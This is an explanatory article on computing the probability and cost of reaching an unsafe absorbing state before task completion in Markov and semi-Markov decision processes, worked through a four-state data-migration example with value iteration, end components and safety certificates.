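# The probability and cost of reaching an unsafe state before a task is finished, in Markov and semi-Markov decision processes

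## Modelling a task that ends in completion or in an unsafe state

A first-passage problem concerns the moment when a random process first enters a chosen set of states. A task that proceeds in uncertain steps until it reaches either completion or an unrecoverable state poses two such problems at once, and the question is which outcome comes first. Given the possible states and the probability of each move between them, we can calculate the probability of reaching the unrecoverable state before completion. Li, Guo and Guo (2023) note in *On reachability of Markov decision processes* that reliability engineers call this the failure probability and actuaries call it the ruin probability.

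The calculation is short. Most of the difficulty is in deciding beforehand what counts as catastrophe, what counts as completion and how much each state has to describe. In the small example below, one of these decisions changes the answer by a factor of nine.

### Basic terms

A Markov chain moves in steps among a set of states, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent picks an action in each state, and the next state depends, with fixed probabilities, only on the current state and that action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy may depend on the whole history of the run, and it is called stationary if it depends only on the current state. Under a stationary policy, an MDP becomes a Markov chain.

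An absorbing state is one that the process never leaves once it has entered. The goal set consists of the absorbing states in which the task is complete, and the unsafe set consists of the absorbing states that count as catastrophe. First passage into a set (also "first hitting") is the first time the process enters it. Write τ_G for the first passage into the goal set and τ_U for the first passage into the unsafe set, with the value infinity if the process never gets there. The unsafe probability from a state s is

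h(s) = P(τ_U < τ_G, starting from s).

Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024) use the same quantity in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* and call a state p-safe under a policy if that quantity is at most p. In the planning literature, a dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. Every unsafe state is a dead end, since the process stays there forever, but a dead end need not be unsafe.

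The mathematics grew out of control problems of the 1960s. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991) traced it to Eaton and Zadeh's work on intercepting a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Derman later called this the first passage problem, Whittle studied related problems under the name "transient programming", and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis then added the name "stochastic shortest path". Limits on failure also appeared early. In *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, Derman (1963) looked for the maintenance rule that gives the longest expected time between replacements while capping the probability of a replacement through certain undesirable states.

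Shortest-path theory assumes that at least one policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld point out in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* that this assumption rules out dead ends, so the theory cannot model an aeroplane that may crash if it flies into a storm. A model with an unsafe set cannot make this assumption.

### The running example

The example has four states, working (W), degraded (D), goal (G) and unsafe (U). The agent could be, for instance, a program that moves a company's records from an old database to a new one. In W the records have a sound backup. In D the backup has failed and the program attempts to restore it. In G every record is in the new database, and in U the records are permanently lost. The agent starts in W, where it can take a fast action or a careful one. In D it has only one action. Every step costs 1.

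| State and action | to G | to D | to U | to W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, fast | g = 0.10 | q = 0.01 | 0 | 0.89 |
| W, careful | g = 0.05 | q = 0.002 | 0 | 0.948 |
| D | 0 | 0 | r = 0.10 | 0.90 |

Solving two linear equations, one for W and one for D, gives h(W) = 0.0099 under the fast action and 0.0040 under the careful one. The starting state is therefore p-safe under either action when p = 0.01, but only under the careful action when p = 0.005.

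Under the fast action, the agent eventually leaves W for G or D, at odds of ten to one in favour of G, so it visits D at least once with probability 1/11, or 0.091. The first visit leads straight to U one time in ten, which contributes 0.0091 to the 0.0099 probability of reaching U. The remaining 0.0008 comes from runs that recover, return to W and reach U after degrading again.

### Harm from which the agent can recover

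Suppose a cautious modeller counts D itself as unsafe. The run then ends on the first visit to D, and the unsafe probability under the fast action rises from 0.0099 to q/(g + q) = 0.091, although the program is unchanged. The larger number includes all the runs in which the backup fails and the program restores it, which is how nine in ten visits to D end.

Every path to U passes through D, so D is what Mazumdar and colleagues call a proxy set, a set that the process must enter before it can enter the unsafe one. The probability of reaching D, 0.091, is therefore an upper bound on h. Calculating this bound doesn't require an estimate of r, so it can be used even if nobody knows how often a failed backup leads to lost data.

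The cautious figure is a poor measure of catastrophe, though, because it excludes everything that happens after D. If engineers improve the recovery procedure so that r falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the true unsafe probability drops to 0.0010 while the cautious figure stays at 0.091. Making D absorbing also removes the rest of the run from the model, including the cost of repair and the chance of finishing late. A state whose harm the agent can undo should therefore stay an ordinary state.

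Some recoverable harms should still be counted separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) does this by adding a flag to the state. The flag starts at 1 and switches permanently to 0 once the process has visited a listed state. Its next value depends only on its present value and the present state, so the pair (state, flag) is again Markov and the run can continue after the harm. With a flag for D, the fast action has three possible outcomes: the program finishes without ever losing its backup with probability 0.909, finishes after losing it at least once with probability 0.081, and destroys the data with probability 0.0099. These outcomes give both competing figures, 0.0099 directly and 0.091 as the sum of 0.081 and 0.0099, without treating D as terminal.

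### What counts as finished

The choice of goal set also affects h. A stricter standard for completion can make a run more dangerous, because the agent works for longer and is exposed to risk throughout. Suppose a colleague checks each finished migration, without adding any risk, and sends one in ten back to W. The effective g then falls from 0.10 to 0.09, and h rises slightly, from 0.0099 to 0.011.

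The scale of the task matters far more. With the fast action, the probability of losing the data at least once is about 0.01 if the goal is a single migration and 0.63 if it is a hundred migrations in a row, each starting afresh in W. Both figures are correct, so "the probability of catastrophe before completion" means little unless the task is specified.

Making the goal absorbing also leaves out any harm that appears after completion. If a program reports success and corrupted records are discovered a week later, the model still counts the run as completed. If such delayed harm is plausible, the model needs further states between the last step of work and G, so that a run reaches G only after the danger has passed.

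### Runs that neither finish nor fail

Many real systems can stop before finishing the task. If the program can halt in D and call for a person, the probabilities from D become 0.1 to U, 0.5 to this safe stop and 0.4 to W. Under the fast action, the run then ends in U with probability 0.0094, at the safe stop with probability 0.047 and in completion with probability 0.943.

The safe stop lowers the probability of completion by almost five percentage points but reduces the unsafe probability h only from 0.0099 to 0.0094. This is because the stop replaces only returns to W and leaves the immediate 0.1 chance of moving from D to U unchanged. Even a stop that took the whole 0.9 would leave h at 0.0091, the contribution of the first visit to D. A stop that acts quickly enough to prevent half of the direct moves to U (0.05 to U, 0.55 to the stop, 0.4 to W) brings h down to 0.0047. How much a shutdown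 mechanism reduces h therefore depends on which existing transitions it replaces.

The stopped runs need their own outcome because the results are distorted without one. If the analyst counts them as failures, the unsafe figure rises to 0.057, six times the chance of real data loss. Counting them as successes gives a completion rate of 0.991, although nearly one migration in twenty is left half done. Discarding them hides the effect of the stop, because the share of U among the remaining runs is then 0.0099, exactly what it was before the stop was added.

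A time limit has the same effect as a safe stop, even if nobody designed it as one. In the example, each step under the fast action ends the run with probability 0.10, whether the agent is in W or D, so a run is still going after n steps with probability 0.9^n. A tester who cuts runs off at 20 steps will therefore see 87.0% completed, 0.86% unsafe and 12.2% unfinished. The unfinished runs can't be counted as safe, because some of them would have ended in U if they had continued.

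A run may never end. Suppose the agent in W has a third action, waiting, which keeps it in W. An agent that always waits has an unsafe probability of zero, the lowest possible, but never moves a record. Li and colleagues use a small example, in which one policy stays put forever and another goes directly to the failure set, to show that the usual equation for the least failure probability can then have more than one solution. Mazumdar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every run ends within some fixed number of steps. The running example does not meet that assumption even without the waiting action, since the agent can stay in W for any length of time. But the chance of continuing then shrinks to zero, so the probabilities of reaching G and U still sum to 1. When they do not, 1 − h is not the probability of success, and reporting h alone makes an agent that does nothing look better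 than it is.

### Ways of fixing the unsafe set

In practice someone has to choose U, and the simplest way is to list the unsafe states. Huh and Yang take the unsafe states as specified in advance, and Li and colleagues allow U to be any subset of the states. A list is easy to audit, and people who disagree about it can argue over particular entries. But any state left off the list counts as safe. Suppose that each fast step in W also carries a 0.001 chance of exposing the records to outsiders, and that nobody listed exposure as unsafe. With exposure in U, h is 0.0196, so leaving it out omits half of the risk.

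Using irreversibility to identify unsafe states removes the need for a list of harms, but it can misclassify states. Kolobov and colleagues define a dead end as a state from which every policy has zero probability of reaching the goal. An algorithm can find these states from the model alone, but the test considers only the goal, and people care about other things too. The safe stop is a dead end if nobody can resume the task from it, so a strict application would put it in the unsafe set with the lost data and return the misleading 0.057. The test would also miss exposure of the records, because the program could still complete the migration afterwards, even though nobody can make the records secret again.

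Kolobov and colleagues give examples of dead ends that differ greatly in severity. A traveller who misses a connecting flight, and therefore a concert, loses the price of a ticket. For a climber on Everest, the dead end is death. Irreversibility also depends on which actions the modeller includes. If the model includes hiring a specialist firm that can recover the lost data, U is no longer a dead end. The irreversibility test is therefore useful for finding candidates for the unsafe set, but it does not determine which of them belong there.

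The remaining approach starts from the size of the loss. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, want to separate catastrophe from mere disappointment, and do it with two reference values. The baseline value V∅ is the expected return, by the designer's true preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected return of a course of events unrelated to those preferences, roughly what would be left if the benefits of past human effort disappeared. For a degree η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

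V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

A robot that knocks over a vase performs below the baseline, which is harmful, but not far enough below it to be catastrophic. In a toy grid world with one square to seek and one to avoid, Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0, so η = 0.5 puts the threshold for catastrophe at 3.9. They contrast this with a simpler definition by Cross and colleagues (2026), under which performance is catastrophic whenever it is at or below a chosen number.

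This comes closer to what people mean by "catastrophe" because it depends on how much people lose. But it does not define a set of unsafe states, because Marklund and colleagues judge an agent design in advance by its expected performance and do not label individual states. Since the test applies to an average, an agent that ruins one run in a hundred can pass if it does well enough in the other ninety-nine, which is the case h is meant to detect.

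One way to turn a loss level into a set of unsafe states is to calculate the expected value of continuing from each state and put every state below a threshold into U. In the running example, suppose that completion is worth 1 and lost data 0, that steps have no cost, and that the agent is careful from now on. Continuing is then worth 0.996 from W and 0.896 from D. A threshold of 0.5 leaves D outside U, while a threshold of 0.95 includes it and raises the unsafe probability of the fast action back to 0.091. The loss approach has the advantage of making the value judgement explicit, but it doesn't remove the need for one.

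For most purposes, a list of unsafe states seems the right final definition. The search for dead ends and the loss level can then be used to check for states the list has left out.

### How much a state must describe

The Markov assumption requires the modeller to include in the present state anything from the past that affects the probabilities of the future. The usual way to do this is to enlarge the state, as Eaton and Zadeh did in their pursuit problem. The pursuer's position alone does not determine what can happen next, so they defined the state as the pair of positions of the pursuer and the target.

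In the running example, D stands for every failed backup, whether it is the first of the run or the fifth. Suppose damage accumulates, so that the probability r of moving from D to U is 0.10 on the first visit and 0.50 on every later one. No single value of r describes this, so the modeller has to split W and D into versions for "no failure yet" and "failed before". With the split, the unsafe probability of the fast action is 0.0130. A model with one D state and r = 0.10, estimated from first failures, would give 0.0099, about a quarter too low. Tests that always start from a fresh backup and end at the first repair would never reveal the error.

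Each yes-or-no fact added to the state can double the number of states. Ten such facts can turn one state into 1,024, which leaves less data for estimating each transition. Two situations can safely share a state if, under each action, they have the same probability of moving to every other state in the coarser model. The model can therefore omit details that don't affect those probabilities, such as which table the program is copying if all tables are equally risky.

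The choice of unsafe set affects what the state must include. If catastrophe means a cumulative loss above some limit, the state must include the loss so far, because a small further loss is harmless when the total is low but can exceed the limit when the total is close to it. If the time already spent in D affects what happens next, the state must include a clock, or the model must use random holding times. Unobservable history is harder to handle because the modeller cannot add it to the state.

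## Computing the probability of an unsafe state before completion

Under a stationary policy, the unsafe probabilities solve a set of linear equations, one for each non-absorbing state. The running example has only two equations. The computation is more complicated when the policy can vary, when a run can go on forever, or when a computer solves the equations by repeated approximation.

### The equations for a fixed policy

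In one step from a non-absorbing state s, the process may enter the unsafe set, with probability b(s), or the goal set, after which it can no longer become unsafe. Otherwise it moves to some non-absorbing state s′, with probability Q(s, s′), and its unsafe probability is then h(s′). Adding these cases gives

h(s) = b(s) + Σ Q(s, s′) h(s′),

where the sum runs over the non-absorbing states s′. In matrix form this is h = Qh + b.

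In the running example, g is the chance of finishing from W, q the chance of slipping from W to D, and r the chance of moving from D to U. The equations are

h(W) = (1 − g − q) h(W) + q h(D)

h(D) = r + (1 − r) h(W).

Substituting the expression for h(D) into the equation for h(W) and collecting terms gives (g + qr) h(W) = qr, and therefore

h(W) = qr / (g + qr).

For the fast action this is 0.001/0.101 = 1/101, and for the careful action it is 0.0002/0.0502 = 1/251. From D, the values are 11/101 (about 0.109) for the fast action and 26/251 (about 0.104) for the careful action.

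The formula is easier to read as odds. The odds of ending in U rather than G are qr to g, or 1 to 100 for the fast action. Halving q, halving r or doubling g would each halve these odds. The careful action cuts q to a fifth but also halves g, so its odds are 1 to 250, lower by a factor of only 2.5.

### Why h is the least solution

The equation h = Qh + b can have several solutions. The unsafe probability is the solution that h_n converges to as n grows, where h_n(s) is the probability of entering the unsafe set from state s within n steps. These probabilities satisfy h_0 = 0 and h_{n+1} = Qh_n + b, and they never decrease with n.

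Now take any non-negative x with x ≥ Qx + b. Since h_0 is zero, x ≥ h_0. If x ≥ h_n, then x ≥ Qx + b ≥ Qh_n + b = h_{n+1}. By induction, x is at least every h_n, and so at least h. Every non-negative solution of the equation also satisfies the inequality, so h is the smallest non-negative solution. Li and colleagues state the result for inequalities as well as equations. This is useful later because any non-negative x that satisfies the inequality gives an upper bound on h without solving the equation.

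Extra solutions appear only if the process can, with positive probability, stay among the non-absorbing states forever. For instance, if the agent in W always waits, the equation for W reduces to h(W) = h(W), which any number satisfies. The correct value is the least non-negative one, 0.

### Expected visits

When every run ends, repeatedly substituting h = Qh + b into itself gives

h = (I + Q + Q² + …) b = Nb, where N = (I − Q)⁻¹.

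The (s, s′) entry of Qⁿ is the probability of being in s′ n steps after starting in s. Summing over n gives N(s, s′), the expected number of visits to s′ before absorption, counting the start as a visit when s′ = s. The probability of reaching an unsafe state from s is therefore N(s, s′) times the probability that the next step from s′ enters an unsafe state, summed over s′.

For the fast action,

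I − Q = [0.11, −0.01; −0.90, 1],

with determinant 0.101. From W the agent makes 1/0.101 = 9.90 expected visits to W and 0.01/0.101 = 0.099 to D. Only D leads directly to U, so h(W) = 0.099 × 0.10 = 0.0099, as before. The expected visits to D slightly exceed the 0.091 chance of ever going there because some runs degrade more than once.

The careful action gives 19.9 expected visits to W and 0.040 to D. Its runs take twice as long, but the agent spends less than half as much time in the only state from which it can lose the data, so a longer run is not necessarily more dangerous.

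### A limited number of steps

The recursion for h_n also gives the probability of a catastrophe within a fixed number of steps. It works backwards from the deadline. With no steps left, the probability is 0 from both W and D. With one step left, it is 0 from W and 0.10 from D. With two steps left, it is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 from W under the fast action. Continuing in this way gives the following probabilities from W.

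| Steps allowed | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.0061 | 0.0015 |
| 20 | 0.0086 | 0.0025 |
| 50 | 0.0098 | 0.0037 |
| No limit | 0.0099 | 0.0040 |

Without a step limit, the careful action is 2.5 times safer than the fast one, but over two steps it looks five times safer. Short tests overstate its advantage because they cut off more of its runs before they finish. After 20 steps, 36% of careful runs are still going, compared with 12% of fast ones.

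### Repeated tasks

If the program performs successive independent migrations, each starting in W, the probability of completing n migrations without data loss under the fast action is (100/101)ⁿ. This probability falls below one half at the 70th migration, compared with the 174th under the careful action.

Over an unlimited number of tasks, both probabilities of staying safe go to zero. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *EigenSafe* that the same happens in most systems that can't be made safe with certainty, so the infinite-horizon probability can't be used to distinguish a good policy from a bad one. They instead compare policies by how fast the probability of staying safe decays. After many steps, each further step multiplies this probability by a nearly constant factor, the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix restricted to the safe states. If the program starts a new migration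 as soon as it finishes the last, that factor is 0.99901 for the fast action and 0.99980 for the careful one.

The careful action is about five times safer per step but 2.5 times safer per task, because each task takes twice as long. A company with a fixed number of databases to move should use the per-task figure, while a service that runs around the clock regardless of how much it gets done should use the per-step figure.

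This calculation depends on the tasks being independent. Suppose half of all installations have a hidden flaw that raises h to 2/101, while the other half can never lose data. The average risk of a single task is still 1/101. A flawed installation is more likely than not to lose data within 35 tasks. But the chance that a randomly chosen installation loses data within 70 tasks is 0.38 rather than 0.50, and it never exceeds one half, however many tasks are run.

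### The lowest and highest risk over all policies

So far the policy has been fixed. If the agent can choose its actions, the lowest achievable unsafe probability satisfies

h_min(s) = min over actions a of [ b_a(s) + Σ Q_a(s, s′) h_min(s′) ],

where b_a and Q_a are the one-step probabilities under action a. Replacing the minimum by a maximum gives the equation for h_max, the highest unsafe probability that any policy can produce. The maximum is useful when nobody knows which policy the agent will follow, since it covers them all. In both cases the right answer is again the least non-negative solution.

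These equations consider one action per state. A policy may in general use the whole history or choose at random, but neither improves on the best policy of this simpler kind. Once the process is in s, its future does not depend on how it got there, so the best continuation is the same for every history. Randomising gives a weighted average of the actions' probabilities, which is never lower than the lowest of them. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, credit Howard and Blackwell in the early 1960s with the result that a single stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, whether the aim is to reach a state or to avoid it.

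The least-solution property gives a short proof for the minimum. If a policy takes, in every state, an action that attains the minimum in the equation, then h_min satisfies h = Qh + b for that policy. The policy's unsafe probability is the least solution of h = Qh + b, so it cannot exceed h_min. It cannot be lower either, because h_min is the minimum over all policies, so the two are equal.

The running example has two stationary deterministic policies, so h_min(W) = 1/251 and h_max(W) = 1/101. Given the careful values 1/251 and 26/251, using the fast action once and then returning to the careful one gives (0.89 + 0.26)/251 = 1.15/251. This is more than 1/251, so the careful action is safer.

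With a deadline, however, the best policy can depend heavily on the number of steps allowed, as Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues point out. Suppose the agent wants the highest chance of finishing the migration before time runs out. With one step left, the fast action is better, since it finishes with probability 0.10 rather than 0.05. With unlimited time, the careful action is better, since it finishes with probability 250/251 rather than 100/101. Working backwards from the deadline shows that the agent in W should be careful with 50 or more steps left and fast with 49 or fewer. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot make this switch unless the state includes the number of steps left.

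### The agent that never finishes

If the agent can also wait in W, the minimum unsafe probability from W is 0, but the agent achieves this only by never finishing. Minimising h alone therefore makes sense only if every available policy eventually ends the run.

Ávila and Junca (2018), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, maximise the probability that the process reaches a desired set in finite time and before it reaches another set. In the notation used here, this probability is P(τ_G < τ_U and τ_G < ∞). Waiting forever then scores 0, the fast action 0.990 and the careful action 0.996.

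Ávila and Junca also study a version that maximises the chance of ever reaching the desired set while capping the chance of ever reaching the undesired set. Here the process continues after it enters the undesired set, so the best action can depend on whether it has already been there, and they enlarge the state to record this. When the states and actions are finite, linear programming solves both versions.

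### End components and false solutions

Waiting in W is the simplest case of an end component. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines an end component as a set of states for which some policy never leaves the set and can get from any state in it to any other. An end component may contain many states. For example, a program that can copy records to a temporary table and back indefinitely, without risk, has an end component with two states.

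End components allow values to justify themselves. With waiting available, the equation for the highest risk from W is

h(W) = max{ h(W), 0.89 h(W) + 0.01 h(D), 0.948 h(W) + 0.002 h(D) },

where the first entry is waiting and h(D) = 0.10 + 0.90 h(W). Every value of h(W) from 1/101 to 1 solves it. If we suppose that W has value 1, waiting in W also has value 1, and the equation holds, although no policy has an unsafe probability above 1/101. For the minimum, every value from 0 to 1/251 is a solution.

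Waiting also means that the method for finding a maximising policy can fail. At the true maximum of 1/101, waiting ties with the fast action because staying in W leaves the value unchanged, but a policy that always waits never reaches U. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires any claimed lower bound on the maximum to also come with a policy, or a ranking of the states by distance, that demonstrates progress towards the target.

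The standard repair depends on whether the program is maximising or minimising the probability. When maximising, it can collapse each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it. In the example, this deletes waiting and leaves 1/101 as the only solution. When minimising, the program first finds the states from which the agent can avoid U forever, sets their values to 0, and solves the equation for the rest. Collapsing W would be wrong in this case because it would remove the policy that attains 0.

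Li and colleagues find the states with value 0 without any numerical calculation. Their procedure starts from the unsafe set and repeatedly adds every state in which all actions have some chance of leading into the set collected so far. When no more states qualify, the agent can stay safe from any state that remains outside the set. In the running example, the procedure first adds D, since its only action can lead to U. If the agent has only the fast and careful actions in W, the procedure adds W next, because both can lead to D. If the agent can also wait, W remains outside the set and has value 0.

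### Stopping too soon

Solving the equations exactly takes a lot of computation for large models. Most model checkers, programs that compute such probabilities from a description of the system, use value iteration instead. They start from zero, apply the recursion repeatedly, and usually stop when no value changes by more than a tolerance such as 10⁻⁶.

Stopping value iteration once the estimate changes by less than a fixed threshold, such as 10⁻⁶, can give a badly wrong answer when events are rare. Suppose a process has a single working state, and each step has a 10⁻⁷ chance of catastrophe and the same chance of completion. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the probability of catastrophe before completion is h = 0.5. Starting from 0, the first round of value iteration gives an estimate of 10⁻⁷. The change is below the threshold, so the program stops and returns 10⁻⁷, which is too low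 by a factor of five million.

The remaining error can be large even when the last change is small. If each change is λ times the previous one, the remaining error is the last change multiplied by λ/(1 − λ). In the running example under the fast action, λ is 0.9, so the error is nine times the last change. In the slow process, λ is 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the error is about five million times the last change.

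Real tools have made this mistake on much less extreme models. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran the model checkers PRISM and Storm on a small MDP whose true maximum was 0.75. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, but a user could not tell from the output how close this was. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule for value iteration until about a decade earlier. Iteration from zero always gives an underestimate, so when the target is an unsafe set, the system looks safer than it is.

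The remedy is to run a second iteration from above, starting at 1 for every undecided state. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop once they are close enough. For a fixed policy, the gap is the probability that the run is still going, because the lower sequence counts unfinished runs as safe and the upper one counts them as unsafe. In the slow process, the gap is still almost 1 after one round, so the program continues, but it needs about 66 million rounds to bring the gap below 2 × 10⁻⁶. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, the two-sided method took roughly 300,000 rounds.

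End components must be handled first. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) explains that the upper sequence converges to the greatest solution, which can differ from the true value only when end components are present. In the running example with waiting, the upper sequence for h_max(W) stays at 1, so the gap between the upper and lower sequences never closes.

Quatmann and Katoen reach tight bounds sooner by using the runs that have already ended. For each state, they compute the share of these runs that ended in the target set, then apply the lowest and highest shares to the runs still going. The slow process has only one undecided state, so both shares are 0.5 and the method gives the exact answer after one step. For the fast action in the running example, plain two-sided iteration places h(W) between 0.0086 and 0.130 after 20 steps, while their method places it between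 0.0098 and 0.023.

### What discounting does to late catastrophes

Operations research and reinforcement learning often avoid these difficulties by discounting, which multiplies the weight of an event by a factor γ below 1 for every step until it happens. Hartmanns and colleagues explain that discounting turns each update into a contraction, so errors shrink at a known rate and stopping rules are simple. But discounting also changes the quantity being computed, because it has the same effect as giving the run a probability of 1 − γ of ending harmlessly at every step.

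With γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 10 keeps 90% of its weight and one at step 500 keeps less than 1%. Discounting reduces the computed risk of the fast action from 0.0099 to 0.0089, a modest error because its runs are short. It reduces the computed risk in the slow process from 0.5 to about 0.00001.

Discounting can also change the ranking of policies. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of catastrophe at its first step, another has a 5% chance at step 200, and both are otherwise safe. With a discount factor of 0.99, their discounted risks are 0.0099 and 0.0067, so an agent that minimises discounted risk prefers the second policy, which is five times as likely to end in catastrophe. Discounting is reasonable for money, because a later loss costs less today, but it is hard to justify for the probability of reaching an unrecoverable state unless the run can stop harmlessly at any step with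 the probability that the discount implies.

### Policy iteration and linear programming

Policy iteration is one of two other methods that are exact in principle. It starts with any policy, solves h = Qh + b for it, and switches to a better action wherever one exists, repeating until no switch helps. In the running example, starting with the fast action gives h(W) = 1/101 and h(D) = 11/101. Using the careful action for one step would lower h(W) to 0.97/101, so the method switches to it. Solving again gives h(W) = 1/251. Switching back to the fast action would not lower this, so the method stops.

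If waiting is available, policy iteration stops at the same point, because waiting only ties with the careful action and so is not a strict improvement, but the true minimum is 0. Li and colleagues avoid this error by first removing the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. The equation for the remaining states then has a unique solution, and their version of policy iteration finds it in a finite number of rounds.

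Linear programming treats the values as unknowns subject to inequalities. For the maximum, it looks for the smallest x such that, in every state s and for every action a,

x(s) ≥ b_a(s) + Σ Q_a(s, s′) x(s′).

This gives 1/101 in the running example even when waiting is allowed, because waiting adds only the condition x(W) ≥ x(W), which is always true. For the minimum probability, we reverse the inequalities and find the largest x, so we must again first set x to 0 in the states from which a policy can stay safe. Linear programming is the only one of the three methods that Hartmanns and colleagues know to run in polynomial time on undiscounted problems. In practice it is often slower than the others on models with more than a few thousand states, and they recommend a sound variant of value iteration as the default.

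Neither method is exact when a computer rounds its numbers. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that the error of policy iteration can be much larger than that of the equation solver it uses. In their example, one action achieves a probability of 0.1 and another 0.5, but the better action's advantage builds up so slowly that the gain in a single step is smaller than the solver's error. Policy iteration therefore does not switch to the better action and reports about 0.1.

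They also built a family of MDPs to test the tools. The agent moves along one of two chains, and each forward step has a 1/2 chance of sending it back to the start. It can instead jump to the good end or the bad end with equal probability. The true minimum and maximum probabilities of reaching a given end are 1/3 and 2/3. With chains of length 20, ordinary value iteration returned 0.247 and 0.500. As the chains grew longer, policy iteration and every linear-programming solver that rounds also eventually failed, typically reporting about 1/2 for both. Tighter tolerances only delayed the failure until the chains were longer. Exact arithmetic with fractions gave correct results but took longer.

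### Proving that the risk stays below a threshold

Often the exact value of h matters less than whether it stays below some limit. We can check this directly with the inequality from the start of this section. If x(s) ≥ b_a(s) + Σ Q_a(s, s′) x(s′) for every state s and action a, then x is an upper bound on the unsafe probability under every policy.

In the running example, we can try x(W) = 0.01 and x(D) = 0.11. From D, the right-hand side is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109, which is below 0.11. From W, it is 0.0089 + 0.0011 = 0.01 under the fast action, 0.0097 under the careful action, and 0.01 under waiting, so it never exceeds x(W). These checks prove that no policy starting from W, even one that uses the whole history, loses the data with probability above 1%. The proof depends on the transition probabilities. If q were 0.011 instead of 0.010, the check for the fast action would fail, and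 the true risk would be 0.0109.

A pair of numbers like this is a certificate, and checking it is much easier than finding it. Chatterjee and colleagues extended Storm to produce certificates, then wrote a checker and proved it correct with a proof assistant. Ordinary rounding often makes a certificate narrowly fail the check, so they round upwards when iterating from above and downwards when iterating from below. The checks helped them find bugs in their own implementation. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) contrasts these certificates, which bound every state, with Farkas certificates, which prove only that the starting state meets a given threshold.

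*PrIC3* (Batz, Junges and colleagues, 2020) searches for such a certificate by refining a sequence of bounds, one for zero steps, the next for one step and so on, while keeping each below the threshold at the starting state. When two successive bounds coincide, that bound satisfies the inequality, which completes the proof.

To show that the fast action keeps the risk from W at or below 0.01, the algorithm needs values for W and D with 0.89 x(W) + 0.01 x(D) ≤ 0.01. Choosing these values is the hard part, because infinitely many pairs qualify and a heuristic has to pick one. A poor choice can make the core algorithm stop without proving that a safe model is safe, so Batz and colleagues add an outer procedure that resolves such cases.

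In a system without probabilities, one path to a bad state refutes the claim that the system is safe, but in an MDP a single path usually has too little probability to show that the risk exceeds a threshold. The most likely route to data loss under the fast action, from W to D to U, has probability 0.001. To refute the claim that the risk is at most 0.009 by adding up paths in order of length, we would need every path of up to 24 steps. PrIC3 therefore returns a part of the model, loops included, in which the total probability of catastrophe is above the threshold.

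## Computing expected cost given that the task succeeds or fails

The unsafe probability h measures how often runs end in catastrophe, but not their cost. For a fixed policy, let C be the total cost of a run and c(s) the cost of one step from state s. In the running example, c is 1 in both W and D, so a run's cost is its number of steps.

### Why the expected cost of reaching the goal is infinite

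Shortest-path theory usually ranks policies by their expected cost of reaching the goal. Under the standard definition, that expectation is infinite for a policy with any chance of failing. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) and *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) both assign an infinite cost to every run that never reaches its target. Under the fast action, 100 runs in 101 reach G after about ten steps on average, but the one that fails makes the mean infinite.

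This is a convention. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for the model checker PRISM explains that its developers chose it because a path that never reaches its target would often accumulate cost forever, as it does when the cost is elapsed time. That is reasonable for an agent that keeps trying, but it makes less sense for U, because the run ends once the records are lost and no further cost accumulates.

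The convention also makes it impossible to compare policies when failure is unavoidable, since the fast and careful actions both have infinite expected cost. The simplest fix is to stop counting when the run enters G or U. The expected cost is then 10 steps for the fast action and 19.96 for the careful one.

### Three different means

This finite figure averages over all runs, including those that fail. It is easy to confuse with the conditional expected costs, which average only over runs with a given outcome, such as success.

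| Mean number of steps from W | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| All runs, until absorption | 10.00 | 19.96 |
| Successful runs only | 9.99 | 19.96 |
| Failed runs only | 10.99 | 20.96 |

The mean cost over all runs is the average of the two conditional means, weighted by the probabilities of success and failure. For the fast action, (100/101) × 9.99 + (1/101) × 10.99 = 10. A conditional mean exists only if its condition has positive probability, as *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (2026) notes for conditional probabilities. An agent that always waits in W therefore has neither a mean cost of success nor a mean cost of failure.

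The three means are close together here, but they can be far apart when failures come early. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) compares a safe route that always reaches the goal at a cost of 20 with a risky one that reaches it only 40% of the time. The risky route costs 25 when it succeeds and 5 when it fails, so its mean over all runs is 13. This is lower than the safe route's cost, even though the risky route costs more whenever it succeeds, because most of its runs fail before accumulating much cost. Adding a penalty of 10 for each failure raises the mean to 19, which is still below the safe route's 20.

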